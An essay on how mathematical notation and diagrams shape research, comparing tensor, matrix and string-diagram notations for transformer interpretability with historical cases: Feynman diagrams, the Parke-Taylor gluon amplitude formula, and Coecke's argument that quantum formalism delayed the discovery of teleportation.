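# How notation and diagrams shape hypotheses in interpretability research

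## What are these notations, and what would it mean for one to steer research?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but it produces the network's weights, millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

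Interpretability researchers have to write a network's computation down before they can analyze it. They can write it as a sum over indices, a product of matrices or one of several kinds of diagram, and every version gives the same numbers. Decades before transformers existed, physicists were already discussing whether the choice of notation also affects what researchers discover.

### A transformer in outline

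Most of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and scores every possible next piece. In *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, Taylor (2024) gives the sizes for GPT-2, an early and fairly small model from OpenAI.

The text first becomes a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum with one vector per token, to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 has twelve layers, and each contains an attention step followed by an MLP step (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron). Neither step overwrites the stream. Each takes a copy, computes something from it and adds the result back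 in, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream holds

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_{k-1}$ is the stream entering layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream after that layer's attention output is added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this form. The form omits layer normalisation, a rescaling that comes before each step.

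Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token to another. For each token, a head scores that token and all the earlier ones, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to mix the information it has extracted from each token, and adds the result to the current token's stream. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. GPT-2 has twelve heads in each layer, and each works with 64 numbers per token instead of the full 768.

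The MLP step treats every token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each through a curved function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 768. The curve makes the step nonlinear, so doubling the input does not double the output. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each vector into 50,257 scores called logits, and softmax turns those into probabilities for the next token.

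Interpretability researchers study what a model's vectors represent and how the model computes with them. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure, often just a direction in the space of possible vectors, that correlates with a concept and causally affects how the model handles it. The usual unit of computation is the circuit, a small set of components and connections that together produce one behaviour. Researchers have described circuits for comparing numbers and for working out who receives something in a sentence. The best-known example involves the induction head. Given "The quick brown fox" and later "the quick brown", it finds the earlier "brown" and predicts that "fox" will come next.

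### One computation in five notations

Let $x$ be a vector of 768 numbers, $A$ a matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns, and $B$ a matrix with 768 rows and 64 columns. Multiplying $x$ by $A$, then the result by $B$, gives a vector $y$ that also has 768 numbers. A GPT-2 attention head applies two matrices of these shapes to the vectors it moves.

| Notation | The example |
|---|---|
| Index sum | $y_i = \sum_j \sum_k B_{ij} A_{jk} x_k$ |
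| Matrix product | $y = BAx$ |
| Tensor network diagram | `—i—[B]—j—[A]—k—(x)` |
| String diagram | `(x)—ℝ⁷⁶⁸—[A]—ℝ⁶⁴—[B]—ℝ⁷⁶⁸—` |
| Computational graph | `x → multiply by A → multiply by B → y` |

The index sum adds up the products over every value of each index that appears twice on the right ($j$ and $k$), and the index that appears once ($i$) labels the result. This form translates easily into code because it writes out every multiplication. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, it is `einsum('ij,jk,k->i', B, A, x)`. The drawback is that the reader has to keep track of the indices. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, gives a formula with four indices in which the network handles each input feature entirely separately, and a reader can discover this only by following one letter through every factor. Taylor has a worse case, a sum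 over thirteen indices that joins ten arrays, where even working out whether the answer is a number, a vector or a matrix takes some patience.

Matrix notation drops the indices and relies on the order of the letters instead, with the matrix nearest the vector acting first. Because $B(Ax)$ and $(BA)x$ are equal, the formula can be read in two ways. In the first, the vector goes through two steps and has only 64 numbers between them. In the second, a single matrix $BA$ takes the input straight to the output. The second reading is simpler to think about but much less efficient to run, because $BA$ has 589,824 entries while $A$ and $B$ have 98,304 between them. Elhage and colleagues make the more general point that engineers tend to describe a model the way they would program it, but when many equivalent descriptions exist, the easiest to read is probably not the most efficient to run. They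 prefer merged matrices for understanding attention heads and remark that implementing the heads this way would be "horribly inefficient".

Matrix notation becomes awkward once an array has three or more indices. Tensor network diagrams, which the physicist Roger Penrose introduced in 1971, avoid this problem by drawing an array as a shape with one line, or leg, for each index. Joining two legs means summing over the index they share, and the legs left loose are the indices of the result. Taylor's sum of ten arrays becomes a ladder with no loose legs, so the result is a single number. The diagrams also make the identity $\mathrm{Tr}(AB) = \mathrm{Tr}(BA)$ almost obvious. The trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) joins a matrix's two legs to each other, so both sides of the equation are the same ring with two shapes on it. *Learning Relevant Features of Data with Multi-scale Tensor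 Networks* (2018) explains in an appendix that only the connections matter, not where the shapes sit on the page.

According to the same appendix, these drawings resemble the usual pictures of neural networks, but every element in them is linear. The notation developed in quantum physics, where, in Taylor's words, "no nonlinearities are allowed, not even copying". Copying is excluded because it would allow two copies of $x$ to be multiplied together, and doubling $x$ would then quadruple the result, which no linear operation can do. Taylor therefore adds bubbles to the notation to represent neural networks. A reader computes everything inside the bubble first, then applies the nonlinear function to the result. Barbiero concedes that nonlinear functions, masking and operations such as "keep the largest few entries" need improvised extensions of this kind.

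A string diagram of the example looks almost identical but follows different rules. The wires stand for types of thing, here spaces of 768-number and 64-number vectors, and the boxes stand for processes that turn one type into another. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) builds such diagrams from a list of permitted boxes, which can be joined end to end where the types match or placed side by side. Two drawings count as the same if one can be deformed into the other with the connections intact and no wire bent backwards. The ring that proves the trace identity is therefore unavailable in the basic version, though other versions add rules for loops. The meaning of the boxes is a separate choice, so the same diagram could stand for matrices, programs or an electrical circuit, and a box can be nonlinear if the chosen meaning allows it. In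 the example, the diagram shows that the pieces fit together and that any of them could be replaced by another of the same type.

The computational graph is the most permissive of the five notations. Its nodes are operations of any kind, its arrows show what each operation passes to the next, and whoever draws the graph decides how much goes into a node. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of such a graph, and their nodes may be whole attention layers, MLP layers or individual features. The graph makes it easy to see routes from input to output and places where an experimenter might cut one. But it leaves out the arithmetic. Barbiero makes this complaint about flowcharts in general, saying that they do not specify what to build. If the example had been drawn as `x → linear map → y`, a reader could not have told that the information passes through only 64 numbers on the way.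 The plain graph also has no rules for turning one drawing into another. The other four notations have such rules, so they are formalisms as well.

### Equivalent reformulations and three claims about them

An equivalent reformulation is a second way of writing the same computation that gives the same outputs for every input. Transformers offer a simple case. The 2017 paper that introduced them stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and add up the pieces:

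$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r_1 + W_O^{2} r_2 + \cdots$$

The output is the same vector, but the right-hand side presents the heads as independent contributors.

The requirement that a reformulation hold for every input excludes much of what is called rewriting. Elhage and colleagues mostly study models without MLP layers, which are different networks rather than new descriptions of models that have those layers. Fixing a head's attention weights at their values on one text also doesn't produce an equivalent reformulation, because the result will generally be wrong for other texts. A discovery that depends on such a simplification is poor evidence for the power of notation.

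Philosophers of science have studied reformulation for its own sake. The standard example is Joseph-Louis Lagrange's mechanics, published in 1788. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) observes that reformulations often bring new patterns of inference even when the predictions stay exactly the same. Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, goes further and argues that a reformulation can change how well people understand something without giving them a different explanation of it. But "understanding" is a broad word, and the idea that notation steers research contains at least three narrower claims.

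The effort claim is that a notation changes how much work a given inference takes. Hunt's *Symmetry and Reformulation* includes the everyday example of Arabic and Roman numerals. Multiplying 47 by 29 is easier than multiplying XLVII by XXIX. This is the least controversial of the three claims, and the ladder of ten arrays already illustrates it.

The agenda claim is that a notation changes which questions its users ask. Someone who writes an attention layer as a sum over heads can hardly avoid wondering what the seventh head does, while the equivalent form that stacks the heads' outputs does not prompt the question. The physicist Richard Feynman, whose diagrams are also a test case, made the general point in his 1965 Nobel lecture. He said that theories with identical predictions may still be "not psychologically identical" to someone trying to move from them into the unknown, because each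 suggests different modifications. He was describing his own working life, partly as advice to students. His account shows that someone well placed to judge found the claim plausible, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

The exclusion claim is that a notation makes some behaviours hard to state or to see. Piedeleu and Zanasi give an example. The expression $f(g(x), g(x), y)$ could mean that a machine copies $x$ and runs $g$ twice, or that it runs $g$ once and copies the result. The difference matters if $g$ takes a lot of computation. Ordinary algebra writes both the same way, whereas a string diagram puts the copying in a different place for each. This exclusion is fairly easy to avoid, though, since a programmer could restore the distinction by writing "let $z = g(x)$" and then $f(z, z, y)$.

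That repair is typical, which limits how strongly anyone should state the claim. Two equivalent formulations of a whole network allow the same inputs and outputs, so any behaviour of the network as a whole that can be expressed in one can be expressed in the other. A notation makes something impossible to express only where it covers less than the full computation, as pure tensor diagrams do with MLP layers. Otherwise, it can only make something take too much work to see. The agenda claim may also rest on effort, if people mostly ask the questions that their notation makes easy to answer. It would still be a distinct claim, because a notation could speed up every calculation in a field without changing the field's list of open problems.

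### Four tests

A new notation usually appears alongside new mathematics, new software and a particular group of people, and any of these might have shaped the research that follows. Four tests help to separate their effects.

The claim that a notation shaped the research agenda has little support if the people who used it were not the first to find the behaviour. If they were first, this supports the claim less than it might seem to, because whoever invents a notation for a problem is generally also among those working hardest on it, and might well have found the behaviour first with any notation.

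A notation was not necessary for finding a behaviour if others found it without the notation, and was not enough if others had the notation and still missed the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues write that most of their mathematical observations were not new. They single out earlier work by Dong and colleagues, who had derived the same expansion of a transformer into separate paths. Dong's group wanted to know what self-attention can express and did not plan to reverse-engineer a trained model. The two groups used the same algebra for different purposes, which suggests that a research group's goals can matter more than its formulas.

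Isolating the effect of a drawing would require comparing cases with the same mathematics, software and people, where only what is on the page differs. The record rarely allows this. Elhage and colleagues, for example, credit a library called Garcon, which gave them access to the insides of models of any size, and an internal website where they could edit a text and watch the attention patterns change. They describe the website as very important to how their thinking developed, and say it is impossible to disentangle who contributed what to the framework. It is therefore hard to attribute the framework to matrices alone.

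The exclusion claim predicts a long delay before anyone notices what a notation hides. If users point out the gap on the day they publish, the notation may have been inconvenient for some purposes, but it did not keep them from seeing the gap. For example, Elhage and colleagues set aside the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and in the same paper called this a major weakness. A gap that lasts for decades in a field that already has the mathematics to fill it would be stronger evidence for the claim. Even then, notation is only one possible cause, since people may have seen no reason to look, or had no experiment that would have made looking worthwhile.

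## Did Feynman diagrams change what physicists studied?

In 1948 physicists had two new methods for calculating with the same theory, one by Richard Feynman that used diagrams and one by Julian Schwinger that did not. By the end of that year Freeman Dyson had proved that both gave the same answers, which makes this a rare case close to a controlled comparison. The historian David Kaiser has also tallied who used the diagrams and for what purposes.

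### How a drawing stands for a term

The theory was quantum electrodynamics (QED), which describes electric and magnetic forces between single particles. In QED, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. To find the probability that they scatter in a certain way, a physicist first calculates a complex number called the amplitude, whose squared size is the probability. The electrons might exchange one photon, two, or more, and each possibility adds at least one term to the amplitude.

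A Feynman diagram shows one way particles could interact, and each part translates into a factor in a formula. Kaiser (2005), in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, gives a simplified version of the rules. An internal electron line from point $x$ to point $y$ contributes $B(x,y)$, the amplitude for an electron to travel between them undisturbed, and an internal photon line contributes $C(x,y)$. A photon line meets an electron line at a vertex, which contributes $eD$, where $e$ is the electron's charge and $D$ covers everything else about the interaction. The physicist multiplies the factors and integrates over the places where the internal events could have happened.

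Take an electron that an electromagnetic field deflects. In the simplest diagram it meets the field at a single vertex. In the next simplest, it emits a photon at point 1, meets the field at point 0 and reabsorbs the photon at point 2. That makes three vertices, two internal electron lines and one internal photon line, so the term is

$$e^3 \int D\,B(1,0)\,D\,B(0,2)\,D\,C(1,2).$$

The series is useful because $e^2$ is about 1/137 in the appropriate units. When two electrons exchange one photon, the diagram has two vertices and the term is proportional to $e^2$. They can exchange two photons in nine ways, each with four vertices and a factor of $e^4$, so each of these terms is less than a hundredth the size of the one-photon term. Terms with three photons are smaller still by a similar factor. Physicists can stop after a few terms and still get a good approximation, a method called perturbation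 theory.

Physicists used perturbation theory before Feynman introduced his diagrams. In the mid-1930s, one of Werner Heisenberg's graduate students attempted just the first round of corrections and ended up with hundreds of terms, some four or five lines long. Physicists could easily lose a term or confuse it with another. With Feynman's method, they could draw every distinct diagram with a given number of vertices and then write one integral for each.

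### Two methods for one theory

QED had a worse problem than bookkeeping: many of the correction terms came out infinite, because an exchanged photon can briefly have any energy. Removing these infinities consistently is called renormalization, and it was the main concern of the 28 theorists who met at the Pocono Manor Inn in Pennsylvania in spring 1948. Schwinger, from Harvard, spent most of a day deriving a method that used only equations. Feynman then gave a hurried talk that hardly anyone could follow. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting to ask how his drawings fitted with the principles of quantum physics, and other listeners asked what the rules were.

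Dyson supplied the rules for using the diagrams. By September he had spent a lot of time with both Feynman and Schwinger, which according to Kaiser nobody else had done. He then showed that their methods were equivalent to each other and to a third, by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga. He also derived the diagrams from first principles and explained step by step how to draw them and translate them into equations. He published all this months before Feynman's own papers appeared.

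The three methods were equivalent reformulations, but some took more work than others. Their inventors had only dealt with the first round of corrections, in a few specific problems. Dyson used the pattern of connections in the diagrams to argue that physicists could remove the infinities from any QED calculation, however complicated. Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, his colleagues at the Institute for Advanced Study, then calculated the next correction to the electron's magnetic moment. They got 1.001147, in units where the simplest theory gives 1. Eight years later, other physicists found mistakes in their algebra that affected the fifth decimal place. Toichiro Kinoshita later extended the calculation to 891 diagrams with eight vertices each.

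The physicist Eugen Merzbacher trained under Schwinger and so knew the alternative well. In his review of Kaiser's book *Drawing Theories Apart*, Merzbacher (2006) credits Dyson with showing that the diagrams were "indispensable" for systematic work at higher orders. This can only mean indispensable in practice, since Dyson's proof implies that the same terms can be derived without them. Merzbacher's account strongly supports the effort claim, but the agenda claim needs evidence about which problems people chose.

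### What physicists used them for

Kaiser looked at every article with Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, from 1949 to 1954, and counted 114 authors. More than four-fifths of the articles came from the young researchers Dyson had coached at Princeton, or from students and colleagues they later taught. Nearly all the remaining authors had dealt with Feynman in person.

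Published instructions were rarely enough to learn Feynman diagrams from. Fritz Rohrlich, one of Dyson's first converts, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave, because nobody in the department had links to the Princeton group. Merzbacher, however, recalls that he and his colleagues in North Carolina taught each other the method from Dyson's lecture notes. Still, most physicists who used the diagrams also had a teacher from a particular circle, so it is hard to separate the notation's influence from the teacher's.

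Dyson had designed the rules for long QED calculations like Karplus and Kroll's, but fewer than 20% of the articles used them for that. More than half were about nuclear particles, including the first four published after Dyson's and Feynman's own.

Perturbation theory did not work for nuclear particles. Experiments put $g^2$, the nuclear counterpart of $e^2$, somewhere between 7 and 57. Even at 7, each additional exchange multiplies a term by roughly seven when in QED it would divide it by 137. The terms that a physicist leaves out are then larger than the ones that he keeps. Late in 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi: "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" (Mesons were among the new particles, and theorists were trying to explain nuclear forces with them.)

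Physicists kept drawing the diagrams anyway and found other uses for them. Some treated them as pictures of collisions and used them to track which particles took part in which reactions, a practice Kaiser compares to botanical classification. Others used them to guess which of two processes mattered more. A diagram with two nuclear vertices and one electromagnetic vertex ought to contribute more than a diagram with one nuclear and two electromagnetic vertices, even if nobody could calculate either.

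Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley went furthest. By the early 1960s they wanted to detach the diagrams from quantum field theory, from which Dyson had derived them, and build a replacement theory of nuclear particles on the diagrams themselves. The central object was the S-matrix, which lists the amplitudes for every possible combination of particles entering and leaving a collision. Merzbacher concludes that later particle theory profited from the proposals but that they fell short of Chew's hopes. Physicists had no dependable way to use perturbation theory for the strong nuclear force until 1973, when David Gross, David Politzer and Frank Wilczek discovered that the force becomes weaker at very short distances.

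### The drawings or the mathematics?

In *Tools without Theories*, the philosopher Chris Smeenk admires Kaiser's history but doubts that it shows the diagrams themselves were so important. He objects that it is difficult to separate the drawings' contribution from that of the underlying mathematics, and his main example is Chew's programme. Chew and others treated an amplitude as a function of complex numbers, with physical energies as a special case. The poles of such a function, the points where it becomes infinite, tightly constrain it, and the physicists read them as signs of particles. Smeenk thinks it plausible that this use of complex analysis was the real innovation, in which case Chew could have developed most of his programme without the drawings.

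Smeenk also asks whether the diagrams can be eliminated in principle. In Euclid's geometry they arguably can't, because some proofs rely on the picture to show that two lines cross, and nobody stated the missing axioms until much later. Dyson saw Feynman diagrams only as an easy way to generate terms. Feynman disagreed, as did later physicists such as Martinus Veltman and Gerard 't Hooft, who held that the diagrams come before the mathematics. As evidence, Kaiser notes that textbooks usually introduce the diagrams long before they derive the rules. Smeenk reasonably replies that the order in which people teach ideas need not be the order in which those ideas depend on each other.

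The objection is hard to answer in Chew's case, but Kaiser has a better reply in the early 1950s articles on nuclear particles. When the series that the diagrams represented stopped working, physicists gave up the calculation but kept drawing the diagrams, which suggests they had not valued them only for the series. Training probably helps to explain this, since homework problems often required students to draw the right diagrams but not to give the formulas. The physicist Philip Anderson later wondered whether he and his colleagues had been "brainwashed by Feynman".

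This doesn't yet show that the diagrams changed what physicists studied. New accelerators were turning up dozens of unexpected particles, and theorists would have wanted to understand them whatever notation they used. Kaiser's figures also cover only articles that contain diagrams. If more than half of the other theoretical articles in the journal were about nuclear particles too, then the physicists who used diagrams were working on the same subject as their colleagues. The figures do support a narrower version of the agenda claim, that once physicists were working on nuclear particles, the diagrams affected which processes they compared and which ones they expected to matter.

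Research goals also changed the notation. Students at Cornell, Columbia and Rochester drew diagrams that looked like their teachers' and suited the problems their teachers cared about. Comparing Schwinger's students with Dyson's circle would be the obvious way to test whether the diagrams changed what physicists studied, but the two groups did not stay apart for long. Merzbacher says that once he had his PhD from Harvard, he was eager to learn the diagrams, "like everyone else".

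### A one-line formula for many gluons

The exclusion claim has a better-documented test in the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Photons do not interact with each other directly, but gluons do, so the number of diagrams grows very fast. Mangano and Parke (1990), in *Multi-Parton Amplitudes in Gauge Theories*, list the number needed when two gluons collide and produce others, at the lowest order of the series:

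| Gluons produced | Diagrams |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 220 |
| 5 | 2,485 |
| 6 | 34,300 |
| 7 | 559,405 |
| 8 | 10,525,900 |

Each diagram is also complicated in itself. A gluon's helicity has only two possible values, depending on whether its spin points along its direction of motion or against it, but the standard rules describe it with a vector of four numbers. Physics Today's *Lovely as a Tree Amplitude* (2004) explains that the symmetries of the theory guarantee that the surplus information doesn't affect the final answer. But it makes the expressions much longer, and most of the terms from the separate diagrams cancel when a physicist adds them up.

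In the 1980s, the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge accelerator planned for Texas, gave physicists a practical reason to do these sums. Ordinary collisions that produced four gluons could look like signs of new physics, so experimenters needed to know how often to expect them. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Jewel at the Heart of Quantum Physics* (2013), one group wrote in 1984 that it might not be possible to evaluate such processes "in the foreseeable future". Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor, at the Fermilab laboratory in Illinois, took this as a challenge.

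Parke and Taylor's main trick was supersymmetry, a hypothetical symmetry that pairs every particle with a partner of different spin. It implies equations that relate the amplitude for six gluons (two going in and four coming out) to amplitudes in which simpler partners replace some of the gluons. The equations are useful even if the partners don't exist, because the partners play no part in the gluon process at this order. In their 1985 paper, which Bourjaily reproduces in *Revolutions in Our Understanding of the Laws of Nature*, Parke and Taylor evaluated 240 diagrams, some of them with partner particles, and the answer took up eight pages of formulas and tables. They checked it numerically and ended with the hope of finding a simple version that would be "a theorist's delight".

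About six months later they guessed one. They had noticed a pattern in the amplitudes for other gluon processes, wrote down a single term that continued it, and confirmed by computer that the term agreed with their long formula. The guess also extended to any number of gluons. In the notation of *From Feynman diagrams to the amplituhedron* (2024), if gluons $i$ and $j$ have negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, then

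$$A_n = \langle ij\rangle^4 \times \frac{1}{\langle 12\rangle\,\langle 23\rangle\,\langle 34\rangle\cdots\langle n1\rangle}.$$

Each bracket $\langle ij\rangle$ is a complex number that depends on the momenta of gluons $i$ and $j$, and its squared magnitude is $2\,p_i\cdot p_j$. The formula gives the part of the amplitude for one cyclic ordering of the gluons, and reordering the denominator gives the rest. It does not cover every combination of helicities, and the known expressions for three negative and three positive helicities, for instance, were considerably longer.

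Parke and Taylor had a formula that worked, but they couldn't prove it or explain why it was so short. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later, and Giele's thesis (1989) includes the proof. Their method builds large amplitudes from small ones. One gluon must connect to the others through a vertex where three or four gluon lines meet, and each of the other lines at that vertex leads to a smaller group of gluons. A physicist can calculate each smaller group once, store the result and reuse it. These are the usual vertices from Feynman's rules, so the older formalism could prove the formula once somebody organised it better.

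Part of the explanation came from string theory. In *Duality and Multi-Gluon Scattering*, Mangano, Parke and Xu (1987) borrowed its method of sorting the contributions by the cyclic order of the gluons. The surplus information cancels separately within each ordering, which is why each has such a simple formula. The three physicists took this as a sign of "a hidden simplicity in QCD", the theory of the strong force.

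Twistors, coordinates for space and time invented by Roger Penrose, the physicist who also introduced tensor network diagrams, supplied another part. Nair (2004), in *An Early Route to MHV Tree Amplitudes*, recalls that he rewrote Parke and Taylor's formula in twistor language in 1988. In 2003 Edward Witten found that the gluons in the formula all lie on a straight line when their momenta are plotted in twistor space, a pattern that is not apparent in the ordinary variables. For amplitudes with three negative helicities, the line becomes a curve given by quadratic equations.

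Witten's result prompted a search for general rules, and in 2004 Ruth Britto, Freddy Cachazo and Bo Feng found a new recursion. It cuts an amplitude into two smaller ones, shifts some of the momenta to complex values that keep every gluon massless, and adds up the results of the different cuts. Each piece is a complete amplitude with no surplus information, unlike a single Feynman diagram. The textbook *Scattering Amplitudes* (2013) uses this recursion to prove Parke and Taylor's formula by induction. The proof assumes that the formula holds for an amplitude with $n-1$ gluons, then attaches an amplitude with three. In 2013 Nima Arkani-Hamed and Jaroslav Trnka described amplitudes as volumes of a geometric object, the amplituhedron, although only in a simplified theory with extra symmetry.

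The newer formalisms were not better for every purpose. In *Twist and Shout!* (SLAC Today, 2008), Michael Peskin liked the 2004 recursion because it was easy to program and to apply to other processes, but he said Berends and Giele's older method ran more efficiently.

So did Feynman diagrams keep physicists from seeing the formula? They certainly made it hard to see, because no single diagram contains any trace of it. But the people who found it were using Feynman diagrams at the time, and they did not need twistors even to write it down. Parke (2018), in *Amplitudes in Gauge Theories*, reprints the abstract of the 1986 paper, which announces a *squared* amplitude. Squaring turns the brackets into ordinary products of momenta. With $s_{ij} = (p_i+p_j)^2$, and leaving out constants, the result for each ordering is

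$$|A|^2 = \frac{s_{ij}^4}{s_{12}\,s_{23}\cdots s_{n1}}.$$

The thirteen-year delay was also fairly short. Physicists had only had a workable perturbation theory for gluons since 1973, and few needed results for six gluons before the collider was planned. The delay is therefore much weaker evidence of exclusion than the longer one before quantum teleportation. Parke and Taylor also had supersymmetry and a fast computer. The case fits the effort claim well, but it fits the exclusion claim only in the weak sense that the diagrams made a pattern hard to find.

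A related gap lasted much longer. Physicists had long taken the amplitude to be zero when all the gluons but one have positive helicity, and the 2024 review cited above still gives this as a general rule. Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that there are exceptions. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) points out that the usual result holds only for generic momenta and that the exceptions occur at special arrangements of them.

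The discovery went much like Parke and Taylor's. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* reports that the physicists worked out small cases by hand from Feynman diagrams and got expressions with dozens of terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons, and an internal version of the model then proved it in about twelve hours. By then physicists had been using brackets, twistors and the newer recursions for years, and most had still missed the exceptions. The assumption of generic momenta, which they had carried over from one formalism to the next, is a more likely explanation than the notation.

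## Did the notation of quantum theory delay the discovery of teleportation?

John von Neumann set out the standard mathematics of quantum theory in 1932, but nobody noticed until 1992, sixty years later, that it allows quantum teleportation, the transfer of one particle's exact state to another particle far away. By comparison, physicists found the short gluon formula about thirteen years after they had a workable way to calculate with gluons.

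In *Kindergarten Quantum Mechanics* (2005), the Oxford researcher Bob Coecke argues that notation delayed the discovery of teleportation. Teleportation follows easily from von Neumann's formalism, he says, yet the discovery took sixty years, so he thinks something must have kept physicists from it. He blames the formalism itself, which he considers too "low level" in the programmer's sense because it describes everything with arrays of complex numbers, much as early programmers wrote everything in 0s and 1s. In *Quantum picturalism* (2009), he adds a second example, the no-cloning theorem, which states that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The proof is very simple, but the theorem dates only from 1982.

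Coecke also cites a 1935 letter in which von Neumann confessed, "I do not believe absolutely in Hilbert space no more". (Hilbert space is the vector space that contains the arrays.) The letter is weak support, because von Neumann's proposed replacement, quantum logic, dealt with single systems and, as Coecke himself points out, never handled entangled ones well. Von Neumann's doubts were probably not about whether his formalism hid what entangled particles can do.

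### Teleportation in the usual notation

A qubit is the simplest quantum system. It has two basic states, $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, and its general state is $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$, where $a$ and $b$ are complex numbers. A measurement gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ or 1 with probability $|b|^2$, and it destroys the original state. Suppose Alice has a qubit in an unknown state and wants Bob, who is far away, to have one in the same state. She can't measure $a$ and $b$ and phone him the values, because her one measurement gives only a 0 or a 1.

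She can do this if she and Bob already share an entangled pair of qubits in the state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Neither qubit of the pair has a definite state of its own, but if Alice and Bob each measured theirs, they would always get the same result. Alice instead measures her unknown qubit and her half of the pair together. She learns how the two are related but nothing about $a$ or $b$. There are four possible results, so she needs two ordinary bits to tell Bob which one she got. Bob then performs one of four fixed operations, and his qubit ends up in the state that Alice's was in. Her measurement destroys the original, so there is never a second copy. Bob has to wait for her message, so no information travels faster than light. Three groups of experimenters demonstrated the effect in 1997 and 1998 (Liss and Mor 2020, *Quantum Communication*).

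To check that this works, write the three qubits in the order unknown, Alice's half, Bob's half:

$$(a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle)\,\frac{|00\rangle+|11\rangle}{\sqrt2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(a|000\rangle+a|011\rangle+b|100\rangle+b|111\rangle\big).$$

Alice's four results correspond to the states $\Phi^{\pm}=(|00\rangle\pm|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and $\Psi^{\pm}=(|01\rangle\pm|10\rangle)/\sqrt2$ of her two qubits. Rewriting those qubits in terms of the four states gives

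$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi^+(a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle)+\Phi^-(a|0\rangle-b|1\rangle)+\Psi^+(a|1\rangle+b|0\rangle)+\Psi^-(a|1\rangle-b|0\rangle)\big].$$

Each result has probability 1/4. If Alice gets $\Phi^+$, Bob's qubit is already in the right state. For $\Phi^-$ he reverses the sign of the $|1\rangle$ part, for $\Psi^+$ he swaps $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, and for $\Psi^-$ he does the swap and then reverses the sign. *Teleporting an Unknown Quantum State via Dual Classical and Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Channels* (Bennett, Brassard and colleagues, 1993), the discovery paper, starts from a different entangled pair, but the calculation has the same form. The mathematics is short and all of it was available in the 1930s, so Coecke's first premise holds.

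### The same result with a bent wire

Coecke developed his string diagrams with Samson Abramsky, a computer scientist. Time runs up the page and each wire is a qubit. A U-shaped wire is an entangled pair, and an upside-down U is one result of Alice's joint measurement.

```
  ╭───╮   │         │
  │   │   │    =    │
  │   ╰───╯         │
```

The unknown qubit enters at the bottom left of the diagram. The middle strand is Alice's half of the entangled pair, and the right-hand strand is Bob's. In this formalism, a bent wire can be pulled straight, so the state that enters at the bottom left comes out at the top right.

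This drawing covers only the result $\Phi^+$, where Bob has nothing to do. For the other results, Coecke puts a box $f$ on Alice's bend and a box $f^{-1}$, which undoes it, on Bob's strand. The boxes slide along the wire until they meet and cancel, leaving a straight wire again. The drawing with boxes covers all four results. It also shows that Alice has to tell Bob which result she got, because the label $f$ appears at both ends.

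The rule about pulling wires straight still needs a proof. Leaving out constants, the U stands for $\sum_i |ii\rangle$ and the upside-down U for $\sum_j \langle jj|$. For any basic state $|k\rangle$,

$$\Big(\sum_j\langle jj|\otimes 1\Big)\Big(1\otimes\sum_i|ii\rangle\Big)|k\rangle=\sum_{i,j}\delta_{jk}\,\delta_{ji}\,|i\rangle=|k\rangle.$$

Here $1$ means leaving a qubit alone, $\otimes$ places two operations side by side, and $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Coecke does this calculation once, and nobody who uses the diagrams has to repeat it.

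The diagrams clearly save work, which supports the effort claim, but the comparison slightly overstates how much. The proof of the rule takes a single line of ordinary index notation, and much of the longer calculation lists the four results separately. Coecke objects that the textbook proof covers only a single qubit, but Bennett and colleagues extended theirs to systems with any number of basic states in the original paper. Coecke's early diagrams also did not show which results together make up one measurement, and they showed Alice's message only as a repeated label. He later added a second kind of wire for ordinary information.

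The drawing also probably wouldn't have convinced anyone in 1950. The middle strand seems to carry the state backwards in time, from Alice's measurement to when the pair was made. Coecke acknowledges that this has caused "serious confusion" even among people who already knew about teleportation. A physicist who had never heard of teleportation might well have thought the picture was a mistake.

### Why did nobody ask?

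Gilles Brassard, a computer scientist and one of the six discoverers, disputed the argument at one of Coecke's talks. By Coecke's account, Brassard said that teleportation came so late because nobody had asked the question, and that once somebody did, finding the answer took a couple of hours. Coecke replied that this was his point: "the badness of the quantum formalism causes the question not to be asked!"

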